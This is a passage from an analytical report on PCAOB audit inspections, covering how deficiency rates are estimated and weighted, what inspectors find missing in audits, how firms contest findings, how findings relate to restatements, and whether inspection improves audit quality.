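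So even a perfectly random sample of 64 audits could not distinguish a firm with one unsupported opinion in 60 from a firm with one in eight. The actual sample is even less informative because inspectors sought out risky audits. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and correcting for the inspectors' selection would require knowing how the risky audits differ from the rest.

Keeping only the random selections would remove that problem but leave too few audits to be of much use for a single firm in a single year. If 18% of a firm's 64 inspected audits were selected at random, about 12 would remain. Even if inspectors found nothing wrong in any of those 12, the firm's true rate could be as high as 24%.

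### Counting audits or counting money

Even if inspectors read every audit in full, they could report more than one average, because audit firms and their clients differ so much in size.

The 2025 results for the six largest US firms show this on a small scale. Inspectors found 39 deficient audits out of 312, so the rate for the typical inspected audit was 13%. The rate for the typical firm was 17%, because averaging the six firms' own rates gives BDO and Grant Thornton, whose rates were above 30%, as much weight as Deloitte.

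The headline rate also depends on how many audits the PCAOB inspects at each firm. Inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four in 2025, although the four firms have different numbers of clients. An estimate for all audits should weight each firm's rate by the number of audits it performs rather than the number inspected.

Investors may care more about the money at stake. The Big Four audit about 80% of the US market by value, so a deficiency rate weighted by market value is roughly 80% of their rate plus 20% of other firms' rate. For 2025 that is 0.80 × 8% + 0.20 × 30%, or about 12%.

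| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four | 20% | 8% |
| All other firms | 47% | 30% |
| All firms, each inspected audit counted equally | 38% | 23% |
| All firms, weighted by market value | 25% | 12% |

Weighting by value cuts the 2025 rate from 23% to 12%. The unweighted rate is closer to how often auditors sign without enough evidence, and the weighted rate is closer to the share of investors' money that depends on those opinions.

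The weighted figures are rough because they assume that, within each group, deficiencies are as common in audits of large clients as in audits of small ones. The true figure would be below 12% if the Big Four's 20 deficient audits in 2025 were mostly of smaller companies, but it could be well above 12% if one was of a trillion-dollar company. Outsiders cannot check this because the PCAOB does not name the companies. However, it charts the six largest firms' results by client revenue, which gives some indication of whether deficiencies are concentrated among small clients.

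### The average audit

The random selections allow a rough correction to the headline rate for 2024. If the 434 audits at yearly inspected firms had been deficient at the 19% rate found in random selections, and the results at other firms had stayed the same, the rate for all firms would have been about 30% instead of 38%. The uncertainty in the 19% alone gives a range of about 27% to 36%. The correction doesn't adjust the results for smaller and foreign firms, because there is no separate rate for random selections at those firms, and it keeps the mix of firms in the PCAOB's inspections.

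Less data is available for 2025. The deficiency rate was 13% at the six largest US firms and 18% at the other firms inspected every year, so the combined rate was between the two. If randomly selected audits again did no worse than the rest, their rate was no higher than the combined rate. We can't tell how much lower it was, because the gap has ranged from one to 18 percentage points.

The 2024 inspections support the firmest conclusion, that the 14 firms inspected every year very probably lacked enough evidence for their opinions in more than one in ten of all their public-company audits. This assumes that the random draw was fair and the inspectors' findings were sound. The interval for the randomly selected audits starts at about 12%, and inspectors read only parts of each audit, so reading the rest could only have revealed more deficiencies.

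## What do inspectors find missing, and are they right?

Inspectors most often find that an audit team relied on company data it had not tested, accepted management's estimates without challenge, or judged a control effective without examining what the person operating it did. Most of these findings probably identify real gaps. Nobody outside the PCAOB can say how often inspectors raise a false finding or miss a real gap, because the PCAOB is not known to have published an estimate of either.

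### Untested company data

Much of the evidence in an audit comes from the company's own systems, such as lists of sales, stock, loans or unpaid bills. Suppose an auditor checks 50 bills from a company's list of unpaid bills and finds them all correct. That test cannot reveal a $5 million bill the company left off the list, so the auditor also needs reason to trust that the list is complete.

In its update on the 2024 inspections, the PCAOB describes audit teams that tested revenue with software that measures how closely sales move with another figure, such as certain costs. Some teams noticed that their data included items unrelated to revenue but did not consider what that meant for the test. Other teams checked that inventory existed using a year-end list that nobody had tested. One team's only work on a subsidiary's inventory was to read the company's own reconciliation.

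A single untested calculation can affect several parts of an audit. In one example, a company used the same calculation in a control over loan losses, stock, accruals and acquisitions, and the audit team never tested the controls over the calculation's accuracy.

This fault appears at firms with very different records. In its report on Grant Thornton, the PCAOB (2026) lists untested data or reports as one of the two most common faults in the firm's nine deficient audits of 2025. The PCAOB also found this fault at Deloitte, which had only three deficient audits.

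### Unchallenged estimates

Many figures in a company's accounts depend on forecasts. Suppose Harrow Pumps, the invented manufacturer, bought a smaller pump maker and values it at $120 million in its accounts. If the smaller company is no longer worth that much, Harrow has to write the figure down and report a loss.

Harrow's managers expect the business to produce $10 million of cash next year. They discount future cash by 10% a year and assume it will grow by 3% a year forever. The value is next year's cash divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate, or 10 / (0.10 − 0.03), which is $143 million. Harrow therefore reports no loss. With growth of 1%, the value would be $111 million and Harrow would have to report a loss of $9 million.

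The auditor has to judge whether 3% growth is reasonable, for example by comparing it with the unit's past growth and with industry forecasts. PCAOB staff found that some teams evaluated the main assumptions behind such estimates only by reading the company's memos. A memo from the managers who chose 3% explains their choice, but it isn't independent evidence that the figure is reasonable. In some bank audits, the team had not even identified the assumptions behind part of the reserve for bad loans.

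Staff suggest that psychology contributes to the problem. An auditor who starts from management's number may stay close to it and give too much weight to evidence that supports it. Some teams also kept their original view of the risks after finding contradictory evidence, so they planned too little testing.

Inspectors also find problems with how large firms audit estimates. The PCAOB (2026) lists the testing of an estimate among PwC's most common deficiencies in 2025. Many of the deficiencies that the PCAOB (2026) found at BDO involved goodwill, other intangible assets and long-lived assets, whose values often depend on forecasts like Harrow's.

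### Controls judged by a signature

Companies often guard against bad estimates by having a senior person review them. Suppose Harrow's finance director reviews the growth forecast every year and signs it. The signature is evidence that a review took place, but an auditor who gives an opinion on Harrow's controls also needs to know what the director compared the forecast with, how large a discrepancy would have led to questions, and whether the director ever asked any.

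PCAOB staff describe an audit team that did not examine the specific steps a reviewer took to check projected revenue growth and costs in a write-down test. Another team made the same mistake with a review of securities prices. In a third case, the reviewer had incomplete information, so even a careful review might have missed a material error. The team did not consider this when it judged the control's design.

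Other teams never looked for an important control. At some smaller companies, one person could write an entry and post it to the books without anyone's approval, and the auditors did not test for a control that would catch the problem. One team tested controls partway through the year but never checked, or even asked, whether they kept working until year-end.

### How reviewers inside the firm miss the same gaps

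An audit opinion normally needs approval from two senior people. The engagement partner supervises the team and reviews its work. The engagement quality reviewer, a second partner or similarly qualified person from outside the team, then evaluates the team's most important judgements. Under PCAOB standards, the firm can't release the opinion until this reviewer approves.

The roughly 180 unsupported opinions that inspectors found in 2025 should therefore all have passed this second review. In each case, either the reviewer missed the gap or saw it and approved anyway, or the firm skipped the review.

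In 2024 the PCAOB criticized some firms' quality control systems because it doubted that their partners' supervision or their second reviews would meet its standards. Firms have also found second reviews hard to fix. When the PCAOB ruled that year on whether firms had dealt with earlier criticisms, it found their responses unsatisfactory more often for second reviews than for any other area.

One likely reason is that the second reviewer relies on what the team has written. For example, a workpaper may say that the team obtained the sales report and matched its total to the accounts. That looks complete unless the reviewer asks whether anyone tested the report.

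PCAOB's *Root Cause Analysis* (2024) encourages firms to look for the underlying cause of a deficiency before choosing a remedy. For example, if a team skipped a test because it ran out of time, more training on the test won't help. The larger firms' recent remedies include training for junior staff and closer supervision, which suggests that these firms blame inexperience and weak review.

### Missing work, missing records and disputed judgement

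A finding that an audit team "did not perform any procedures" on a figure is easier to verify than a finding that its procedures were insufficient. The PCAOB's charts group deficiencies by the audit standard the firm breached, so they do not show how many findings are based on missing work, missing records or a disputed judgement.

| Problem | Example from the PCAOB staff update | What could settle a dispute |
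|---|---|---|
| The team did not do the work | No test of whether stock was worth its recorded value | A search of the workpapers |
| The team may have done the work or had a good reason to skip it, but did not record this | No letters asking customers to confirm what they owed, and no recorded reason for leaving them out | Other written evidence from the time of the audit |
| The team did the work, but inspectors consider it inadequate | A sample of loans that inspectors did not think represented the whole loan book | Expert judgement, and experts may disagree |

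The PCAOB's documentation standard, AS 1215, requires the firm to show that it did the work. If the workpapers don't show a test, the firm needs other persuasive evidence of it, and an oral explanation alone is not enough. Under this rule, inspectors will sometimes fault a team that did the work but kept poor records. Without it, any firm could answer a finding by saying that the team did the test but forgot to record it.

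Inspectors also find the opposite error, a record of work that nobody did. Auditors' reports on many companies describe the hardest matters in the audit and how the auditor dealt with them. In 2024 inspectors found some reports that described procedures the team had not performed, or had performed differently. An investor who read such a report would have thought the audit was more thorough than it was.

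### The firms' objections and the PCAOB's answer

Audit firms object that inspectors second-guess reasonable decisions in hindsight. For example, an audit team has to decide in February, shortly before a filing deadline, how many loans to test. The inspector arrives months later, reviews only a few areas of the audit, and may know that a large borrower has since defaulted.

Hindsight could bias an inspector's view of a sample or a forecast. It is a much weaker objection to a finding that the team ran no test, because later events cannot change whether the team ran one.

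Firms have also described findings to clients as paperwork faults or differences of opinion. The PCAOB (2012) responded with a release for audit committees, the board committees that hire auditors. The release advises committees to treat such descriptions "with skepticism", according to WilmerHale's *PCAOB Focuses on Audit Committee Interactions with Auditors*. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Offers Advice to Audit Committees on Inspections* quotes the PCAOB as saying that its "report findings are serious matters".

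The Board has kept to that position. In a filing in the SEC's *Proposed Rules on a Firm's System of Quality Control* (2024), it states that in all the deficient audits of 2022, the auditors had issued opinions without completing the required work. This explains what a correct finding means but is not evidence of how often findings are correct.

The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, accepts much of the PCAOB's definition of a deficiency. It wrote in August 2026 that deficiencies generally mean the auditor signed without sufficient evidence. It mainly objects to what readers infer from the findings, since few of them lead to a restatement.

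Some firms have publicly accepted their results. After inspectors found 25 of 54 EY audits (46%) deficient in 2022, the firm issued what Accounting Today's *PCAOB dings EY, other big firms in new inspections* calls "a major mea culpa". EY's *Our commitment to audit quality* (2025) presents the fall in that rate to 28% in 2024 as a key measure of the firm's progress, so EY can't easily dismiss a rise as meaningless.

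Later events occasionally confirm a finding. In its report on EY's 2023 inspection, the PCAOB (2024) notes that two companies revised their reports on internal control, and EY changed its opinions on those controls to adverse. EY's original opinions had been wrong as well as unsupported. Most findings get no such public test. If a firm does the missing work and finds nothing wrong, the company has nothing to correct.

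### Contesting a finding

A firm's objections can lead the PCAOB to drop a finding before publication. The revision of the 2024 results shows roughly how often possible findings are dropped at a late stage. When the PCAOB first estimated a rate of 39%, results were final for the six largest firms but not for about 230 audits at other firms. The later figure of 38% implies that about eight of those 230 audits were no longer counted as deficient. Because both percentages are rounded, the true number could be anywhere from close to zero to 16.

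Such a small number could mean that most findings were well founded, that the staff give firms' objections little weight, or that firms don't think it worthwhile to object.

A firm that still disagrees can take the dispute to the SEC. The law firm King & Spalding argues in *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings*, a memo dated 29 July 2026, that "there has never been a better time" to do so, noting that the SEC and the PCAOB have new leaders who want a less aggressive inspection programme. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said in December 2025 that a fresh look at inspections could help "avoid unnecessary inspection findings". King & Spalding represents accounting firms in these disputes, so it has a commercial interest in encouraging them.

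According to the memo, the Board can change a staff finding for any reason, including that the staff read a standard too aggressively. If the firm then requests an SEC review within the 30 days allowed, the SEC has another 30 days to decide whether to take the case. If the SEC takes the case, the PCAOB has 15 days to respond, and the SEC must rule within 75 days of taking it unless it has good cause for delay.

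During the SEC's review, the PCAOB normally publishes the report with the disputed passages blacked out. The SEC can reject or change a finding only if the finding is "arbitrary and capricious" or otherwise inconsistent with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Two SEC officials called this a "high hurdle" in May. A finding can stand even if the SEC's own staff would have judged the audit differently, so a firm's loss in a review is only weak evidence that the inspectors were right.

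King & Spalding identifies four small firms whose inspection reports suggest that they challenged the PCAOB's findings. The PCAOB later republished the reports on Fiondella, Milone & LaSaracina and on TAAD without the redactions, so either the SEC did not object to the findings or it had the PCAOB revise them first. For Mancera, the PCAOB kept the passage hidden and removed the wording that said a review was pending, which suggests that the firm won. GreerWalker's report, from September 2025, was still redacted when the memo appeared. Because the SEC would normally have ruled by about late January 2026, King & Spalding infers that GreerWalker probably won too, although the SEC may have extended the review.

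The public record therefore contains one probable success and one possible success, while inspectors find hundreds of deficient audits a year. Firms may have succeeded more often in private. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) explains that firms' responses to draft reports are confidential, so a finding can be dropped without a public trace. A company's audit committee can still ask its auditor which findings were removed from the draft and why.

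King & Spalding also advises firms to ask the SEC to have all signs of a redaction removed. If the SEC agreed, outsiders could no longer count even the challenges that visible redactions now reveal.

### Do findings match other signs of a poor audit?

If inspectors' findings were mostly arbitrary, they would have no relation to other signs of poor auditing. The accounting researcher Aobdia tested this in *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* by comparing 15 academic measures of audit quality with confidential data from PCAOB inspections and audit firms' internal inspections.

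Three of the measures had a statistically significant relationship with both sets of inspections: whether the company restated its accounts, whether its earnings met or beat zero, and the size of the audit fee. Researchers watch companies that only just avoid a loss because managers may have inflated earnings to do it. Seven had a significant relationship with only one set, and five with neither.

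An earlier draft, Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, covers 3,997 PCAOB-inspected audits from 2003 to 2012, of which 27% had a finding of the kind now published in Part I.A. A finding was about 11 percentage points more likely when the company restated its financial statements, and about seven points more likely when it met or beat zero earnings. These results held after a statistical adjustment for the PCAOB's preference for inspecting risky audits.

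Inspection findings may be linked to restatements partly because the extra work that follows a finding sometimes leads to a restatement. The link between findings and reported earnings is better evidence that inspectors detect real problems, because the company reported those earnings before the inspection.

Aobdia also reports in the draft that audits with a "going concern" warning, in which the auditor expresses doubt that the company can stay in business, were more likely to have an inspection finding. This was surprising because earlier researchers had often treated such a warning as a sign of a good audit. One possible explanation is that the warning protects the auditor against lawsuits, so the team does less work. Another is that failing companies keep poor records, which makes them harder to audit.

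Together, the public measures explained only 6% to 15% of the variation in findings. Many of the findings could therefore be false, but the low percentages don't prove that any were. Most of the measures reflect the quality of the company's accounting as well as the auditor's work, so a careless audit of an honest, well-run company will look fine on nearly all of them. Inspectors also read only part of each audit, which weakens any relationship between their findings and measures that cover the whole company.

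The academic measures may be poor too. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng's *Measuring Audit Quality* points out that there was little evidence the common measures capture audit quality at all. It tests the measures against detailed allegations about auditors' conduct in lawsuits and regulatory cases. Those allegations are also an imperfect benchmark, since some are false and many bad audits never lead to a case.

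### What auditors think of the inspectors

Auditors have generally rated inspectors as competent. Aobdia's draft cites a survey of 107 partners at large firms, who agreed that inspections were very detailed within the areas covered. In another survey, smaller firms agreed that inspectors had adequate technical knowledge. Inspectors are former auditors with an average of 12 years in public practice, according to one study Aobdia cites.

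The 20 experienced auditors interviewed for *U.S. Auditors' Perceptions of the PCAOB Inspection Process* (Johnson, Keune and Winchel, 2019) expressed much less trust in the process. Their desire for a clean report substantially affected how they worked, but they questioned parts of the process and what inspectors expected of them. The researchers conclude that auditors comply because they fear enforcement, not because they agree with the PCAOB about what makes a good audit.

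*PCAOB Inspections* (Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter, 2019) draws on 55 surveys and 20 interviews of auditors from various ranks and firms, collected between 2012 and 2017. Participants compared inspectors to a prosecutor, judge and jury in one. They thought inspections had improved audits but had also led to excessive documentation and a "box ticking" approach that left less room for critical thinking.

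The study also suggests that a competent inspector and a competent auditor can disagree because inspectors start from the PCAOB's standards and auditors from their own firm's methodology. A team may follow the firm's manual exactly and still receive a finding because the manual requires less than the standards do. The team will feel the finding is unfair, even though the firm's opinion lacked support.

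Neither interview study can show how often inspectors' findings are wrong. Both samples are small, and auditors have an interest in how people view the regulator that inspects them. The interviews are better evidence that many auditors disagree with inspectors about how much work is enough.

### Missed faults and false findings

Firms have good reason to publicize inspectors' findings that are wrong, but nobody has a similar reason to publicize faults that inspectors missed. Aobdia reports that fieldwork on one audit takes about a week on average, and inspectors spend that time on selected areas. A long, tidy file can also hide weak reasoning, and a firm can hide a missing test by altering its workpapers. Loyola University Chicago's *U.S. Auditing Watchdog's Inspections Program Needs Work* reports that former inspectors want inspections to cover more.

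The effect of both kinds of error fits into one equation. Let *p* be the true share of inspected audits with an unsupported opinion. Let *s* be the chance that inspectors catch such an audit, and *f* the chance that they issue a false finding against a sound one. The observed deficiency rate, *r*, is then:

*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

The first term is the share of audits with a correct finding, and the second is the share with a false finding. Solving for the true rate gives *p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

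Suppose the observed rate is 25%, inspectors catch 60% of unsupported opinions, and they fault 10% of sound audits. The true rate of unsupported opinions is then (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 30%. Out of 1,000 inspected audits, 300 would have unsupported opinions, of which inspectors would catch 180 and miss 120. They would also fault 70 of the 700 sound audits. The observed rate would be too low, even though 70 of the 250 findings, or 28%, were false.

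The 60% and 10% are invented values, and other values give very different answers for the same observed rate of 25%:

| Chance of catching a fault (*s*) | Chance of a false finding (*f*) | True rate (*p*) | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 28% |
| 60% | 20% | 13% | 70% |
| 90% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 33% |

Inspectors' errors also make it harder to compare deficiency rates between years. If inspectors became half as likely to issue a finding on any audit, good or bad, the observed rate would halve even if the audits hadn't changed.

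As long as inspectors are more likely to fault a bad audit than a sound one, the share of sound audits they fault (*f*) can't be higher than the published deficiency rate (*r*). The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, so inspectors faulted at most about 12% of the sound Big Four audits they reviewed that year. If they were no more likely to fault a sound audit in 2023, when the rate was 26%, more than half of that year's findings against the Big Four were correct. That conclusion would be weaker if inspectors became stricter between 2020 and 2023.

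The PCAOB could measure its errors more directly by having a second team inspect some of the same audits without seeing the first team's results. With the invented values of 60% and 10%, and a true rate of 30%, the second team would confirm only 46% of the first team's findings if the teams' mistakes were independent. Under the same assumption, the PCAOB could calculate *p*, *s* and *f* by adding a third team. PCAOB staff write in their 2024 update that they assess the quality and consistency of their inspections, so they may already have some of the data.

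## How often does an unsupported opinion cover a wrong financial statement?

Unsupported opinions rarely lead to a restatement. In the 2023 to 2025 inspections of the six largest US audit firms, inspectors found 219 deficient audits, and four of the audited companies restated their accounts as a result of the inspections. More of the accounts were probably wrong, but nobody knows how many, because inspectors cannot check the companies' books.

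### One restatement in 312 audits

The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, wrote in August 2026 that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 resulted in a restatement. Counts in Accounting Today confirm that this figure covers only audits by the six largest firms. The PCAOB reviewed 780 audits in total that year.

Inspectors found 39 of the 312 audits deficient. An inspection that finds no fault seldom gives anyone a reason to reopen the accounts, so one in 39 (2.6%) is a more useful ratio than one in 312 (0.3%).

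The Center correctly adds that the number of restatements has been in single digits in recent years. The table below combines the PCAOB's reports on the six firms. It includes only corrections that the PCAOB links to its inspections, and it counts each audit once, under the most serious correction.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Three years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits inspected | 287 | 312 | 312 | 911 |
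| Deficient audits | 99 | 81 | 39 | 219 |
| Company restated its accounts | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Company and auditor revised only their ICFR reports | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Company made a smaller correction | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

BDO audited two of the four companies that restated, and PwC and EY audited one each. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) lists no corrections in any of the three years.

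Counting restatements also misses wrong opinions on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), such as the two that EY changed to adverse after its 2023 inspection. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) lists no restatement by either company. Adding the six ICFR cases to the four restatements gives ten audits out of 219, or 4.6%, in which an inspection exposed an incorrect opinion.

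### The errors that came to light

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C.* (2026) describes the one restatement in the Center's count. A health care company reported an expected loss on business units it planned to sell. It had valued certain assets at less than zero, recorded a loss larger than the recorded value of everything being sold, or both. Accounting rules don't allow either. BDO had tested the company's reviews of these values without noticing the problem. After the inspection, the company restated its accounts, and BDO changed its ICFR opinion to adverse.

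A second company with a deficient 2025 audit also restated, but the Center's figure excludes it. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026), an industrial company had wrongly classified its convertible debt, which lenders can exchange for shares, as a long-term liability. Inspectors faulted PwC for missing the error. The company found it separately and restated, so the PCAOB describes the restatement as "unrelated to our review" and does not list the audit among those with an incorrect opinion. Including this case, companies later restated the accounts in two of the 39 deficient audits (5%).

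Inspectors also faulted PwC for missing errors in two companies' disclosures of revenue they had contracted for but not yet earned. One of these companies corrected the figure in a later filing. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Grant Thornton LLP* (2026) mentions another company that left out a required disclosure. In total, at least five of the 39 deficient audits, or 13%, covered accounts with a known error, although three of the errors were in disclosures and may not have been material.

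Most of these errors came from misapplying accounting rules, which an inspector can often spot by reading the file and the published accounts. False records, such as the invented sales, missing bills and misdated deliveries in the Harrow Pumps example, are much harder to spot that way.

### Why the true number is probably higher

An error leads to a restatement only if someone looks again, finds it, judges it material and corrects it. Some errors will drop out at each step.

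After an inspection, the audit firm itself usually checks whether the financial statements were wrong. PCAOB staff write in their 2024 update that this extra work may confirm the original opinion or uncover an error, but they don't report how often either happens. Inspectors may check a sample of firms' follow-up work, but in the BDO case they did not review the additional audit work related to the restatement.

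The firm has an interest in confirming its first opinion. The matter is usually closed if the firm finds no material error, but if it finds one, it has to tell its client that it approved wrong accounts, and investors may sue.

The audit firm also chooses the follow-up test. Suppose $40 million of Harrow's $400 million in sales belongs in the following year. If the firm checks the delivery dates of 25 sales picked at random, with each sale's chance of selection proportional to its size, it has a 93% chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) of including at least one misdated sale. If it only checks that customers eventually paid, it will find nothing wrong, because the sales were real.

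This bias has limits, because a firm that confirms a false opinion risks a more serious scandal later, and the PCAOB can criticize or discipline firms that respond inadequately to a finding. Firms probably choose a convenient test or read a borderline result generously more often than they deliberately cover up a misstatement.

Even when someone finds an error, the company may decide that it does not require a full restatement. Mayer Brown's *CAQ Report on Financial Statement Restatement Trends* (2024) explains that in a "Big R" restatement, the company or its auditor concludes that investors can't rely on the earlier accounts, and the company must announce this in a special filing. For less serious errors, a company can adjust the old figures in its next accounts. Two KPMG clients did so after the 2023 and 2024 inspections, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026). Managers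 generally prefer the less public correction, and they make the first judgement about which is needed.

The Center's figure also excludes the firms with the worst inspection results. Inspectors found about 140 more deficient audits in 2025 at smaller US firms and foreign firms.

### The case for judging audits by restatements

Investors rely on the accounts and never see the auditor's workpapers. If the accounts are nearly always right, investors may reasonably care little about gaps in the workpapers. NACD, an association of corporate directors, cites a study commissioned by the Center in which some investors considered deficiencies material only if a restatement followed.

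Christina Ho, then a PCAOB board member, made a similar argument in September 2024, as Soyoung Ho reports in *PCAOB Chair Williams Criticizes Restatements as Indicator of Audit Quality*. Christina Ho accused the PCAOB of "painting a dire picture" of audit quality and pointed out that restatements of all kinds had fallen from 858 in 2013 to 402 in 2022, and that fewer than 5% of audits in the 2023 inspection reports had incorrect opinions. At the six largest firms, the share was under 2% (five of 287).

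The way inspectors choose audits strengthens her case. They mostly pick companies whose accounts look likely to be wrong, so errors should be more common among them than among companies in general. Four restatements in three years is a small number for such a group.

Erica Williams, who chaired the PCAOB at the time, replied that a company's own staff and controls may produce correct accounts "despite the auditor's lack of diligence". She also said that a poor audit can miss errors that stay undiscovered unless a new auditor finds them, and that companies don't restate accounts for errors nobody has discovered.

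Both arguments can be right, because most accounts can be correct even if many audits would fail to catch an error. A fall in restatements could mean either that auditors are catching more errors before publication or that fewer people are finding errors afterwards.

### An example with 1,000 companies

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 companies prepare their accounts and 3% of them make a material error. A strong auditor would catch 80% of these errors before publication, and a weak auditor would catch 30%. A third of the errors that reach publication would eventually be discovered and lead to a restatement.

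| | Strong auditor | Weak auditor | No audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with a material error | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Errors caught before publication | 24 | 9 | 0 |
| Wrong accounts published | 6 | 21 | 30 |
| Share of published accounts that are right | 99.4% | 97.9% | 97.0% |
| Later restatements | 2 | 7 | 10 |

The weak auditor approves 3.5 times as many wrong accounts as the strong one, yet nearly 98% of the accounts it approves are right. This is mostly because the companies would get 97% of the accounts right with no audit.

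One restatement among the 39 deficient audits of 2025 is no evidence that those audits worked. If 3% of the companies had made material errors and the auditors had caught none, about one of the 39 would have published wrong accounts.

Such a small sample also can't distinguish strong auditors from weak ones. Under the same assumptions, the chance of seeing no restatements in 39 audits is 92% for the strong auditor and 76% for the weak one.

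The example assumes that companies make the same number of errors whoever audits them. But managers who know their auditor rarely checks may become careless or dishonest, so weak audits could gradually increase the number of errors.

### Restatements after a change of auditor

The PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025) reports a general rate of Big R restatements of around 3% a year from 2005 to 2024, covering restatements with any cause at companies of all sizes. The 2025 figure, that 2.6% of deficient audits led to a restatement, covers only restatements linked to an inspection at clients of the six largest firms. Comparing the two rates therefore doesn't show whether deficient audits are worse than others.

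The same PCAOB analysis offers some evidence that auditors leave errors undiscovered. Just under 30% of the restatements came within a year after the company changed auditors, although only about 11% of companies change auditors in a typical year. From these figures, one can estimate the restatement rate for each group:

- Companies with a new auditor: 0.30 × 3% / 0.11, or about 8%
- Companies that kept their auditor: 0.70 × 3% / 0.89, or about 2.4%

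Companies with a new auditor were more than three times as likely to restate as companies that kept theirs. One explanation is that new auditors find errors their predecessors missed or accepted. If that explained the whole difference, and the two groups were otherwise similar, another 6% or so of the companies that kept their auditor would have restated if they had changed too.

However, companies that change auditors are not typical. Some have disagreed with the old auditor about their accounts, and some auditors resign because they no longer trust a client. Such companies would probably restate more often even if the new auditor were no more careful than the old one. The 6% is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on how often a new auditor would find errors in a year than as an estimate of hidden errors.

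### Do inspection findings predict wrong accounts?

If deficient audits let more errors through, restatements should be more common after them than after sound audits. Aobdia found a link between inspection findings and restatements that supports this.

Part of this link may come from how the PCAOB chooses audits. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* uses data on PCAOB searches and a list of KPMG audits inspected in 2016 to study which audits attract inspectors' attention. It suggests that the PCAOB relies too much on obvious warning signs, including restatements, changes of auditor and departures of finance chiefs. An inspector who already knows that a company has restated knows where to look for the auditor's mistake, so the restatement helps produce the finding.

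Constance, Lennox and Li (2025), in *PCAOB inspection deficiencies and future financial reporting quality*, reduce this problem by looking at misstatements after the PCAOB published its reports. They find that firms with more deficiencies in their reports later had more misstatements across all their clients, including those that inspectors never looked at. The deficiencies therefore seem to reflect how a firm works in general.

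An auditor's failure to understand the client's accounting procedures or policies was the clearest predictor of later misstatements. For Big Four firms, it was the only type of deficiency that predicted them. For other firms, poor testing of the figures and poor assessments of whether the client could stay in business also predicted misstatements.

Wang's *PCAOB inspection of audit firms and client financial statement restatements* also finds that, for goodwill (the premium a company pays over the value of a business's identifiable assets), deficiencies involving a breach of accounting rules were more closely linked to goodwill restatements than other deficiencies were. For revenue, such a breach made no difference to the link.

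Both studies imply that a simple count of deficient audits combines deficiencies that often accompany wrong financial statements with others that seldom do. Two audit firms with the same deficiency rate could therefore pose quite different risks to investors.

### What the deficiency rate measures

The deficiency rate measures how reliably auditors do the checks meant to catch material errors. It gives little direct information about how many accounts are wrong, because that also depends on how often companies make errors. The single restatement of 2025 also doesn't show that the auditors would have caught an error at the other companies.

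To estimate how many financial statements are wrong, independent auditors would have to repeat a random sample of audits with full access to the companies' records and staff. The sample would have to be large because, if 2% of financial statements were wrong, repeating 500 audits would find only about ten cases on average, even if the second auditors missed nothing.

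## Does inspection improve audits or only inspection results?

Inspection appears to improve audits. After inspectors fault an audit, the firm spends more hours on that client, and the client later restates its accounts less often. Investors also responded more strongly to companies' reported earnings once the PCAOB began inspecting their auditors. But audit teams concentrate effort on the work they expect someone to check, and some put in less effort after an inspection finds no problems. KPMG used leaked lists of upcoming inspections to rework its files.

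### How inspection could change an audit

The threat of inspection alone may make an audit team test more. If inspectors find a fault, the team can correct it in next year's audit. The firm could lose clients after a bad public report, and criticism of its quality control system could force it to change training or supervision for everyone.

Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, divide the threat of inspection into two parts. A firm that cuts corners risks a finding in the current inspection, and a finding brings closer scrutiny in later ones. In their model, the probability of a reported deficiency is *q* × *π*, where *π* is the chance that the firm's work is deficient and *q* is the chance that inspectors detect and report the deficiency. More effort by the firm lowers *π*, and a bad record raises *q*.

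Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful firm has a 20% chance of deficient work and a careless one has a 50% chance. Inspectors catch half of deficiencies at firms with clean records and 80% at firms with a recent finding. If a firm with a clean record becomes careless, its chance of a finding this year rises from 10% to 25%. If it then becomes careful again, a finding this year would raise its chance of another next year from 10% to 16%. Carelessness therefore adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a finding this year but only about one point next year (15% of six points). In this example, nearly all the deterrence comes from the current inspection. Liu and Matsuno plan to estimate the real proportions from data on deficiencies and audit hours, but their paper is a proposal and has no results yet.

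Publicity probably puts little pressure on the largest firms, because the PCAOB doesn't name the companies whose audits it faults. *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality* (Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues) studies auditors with so few clients that investors can guess which company an inspection report describes. Those companies' share prices rose after clean reports and fell after bad ones. Prices didn't react when investors couldn't link a result to a company, as is normally the case for Big Four clients.

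Inspection can also raise average audit quality by driving out low-quality firms. Liu and Matsuno review earlier research that found some of these firms left the market when inspections began, while the market shares of the remaining firms changed little.

### Auditors that inspectors could not reach

The effect of inspection is hard to measure within the United States because every auditor of a public company is subject to it. Foreign auditors provide a comparison. The law also requires the PCAOB to inspect the auditors of the many foreign companies that list their shares in the US, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in.

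*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in countries that admitted PCAOB inspectors with auditors in countries that did not. Auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report material weaknesses in its controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had not differed in these respects before PCAOB inspections began.

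Countries that refuse foreign inspectors may differ from those that admit them in other ways that affect audits, and those differences could have grown over the same period. For example, the countries that admitted the PCAOB may also have had stronger regulators of their own. But Lamoreaux found the effect both in countries with a local audit regulator and in countries without one.

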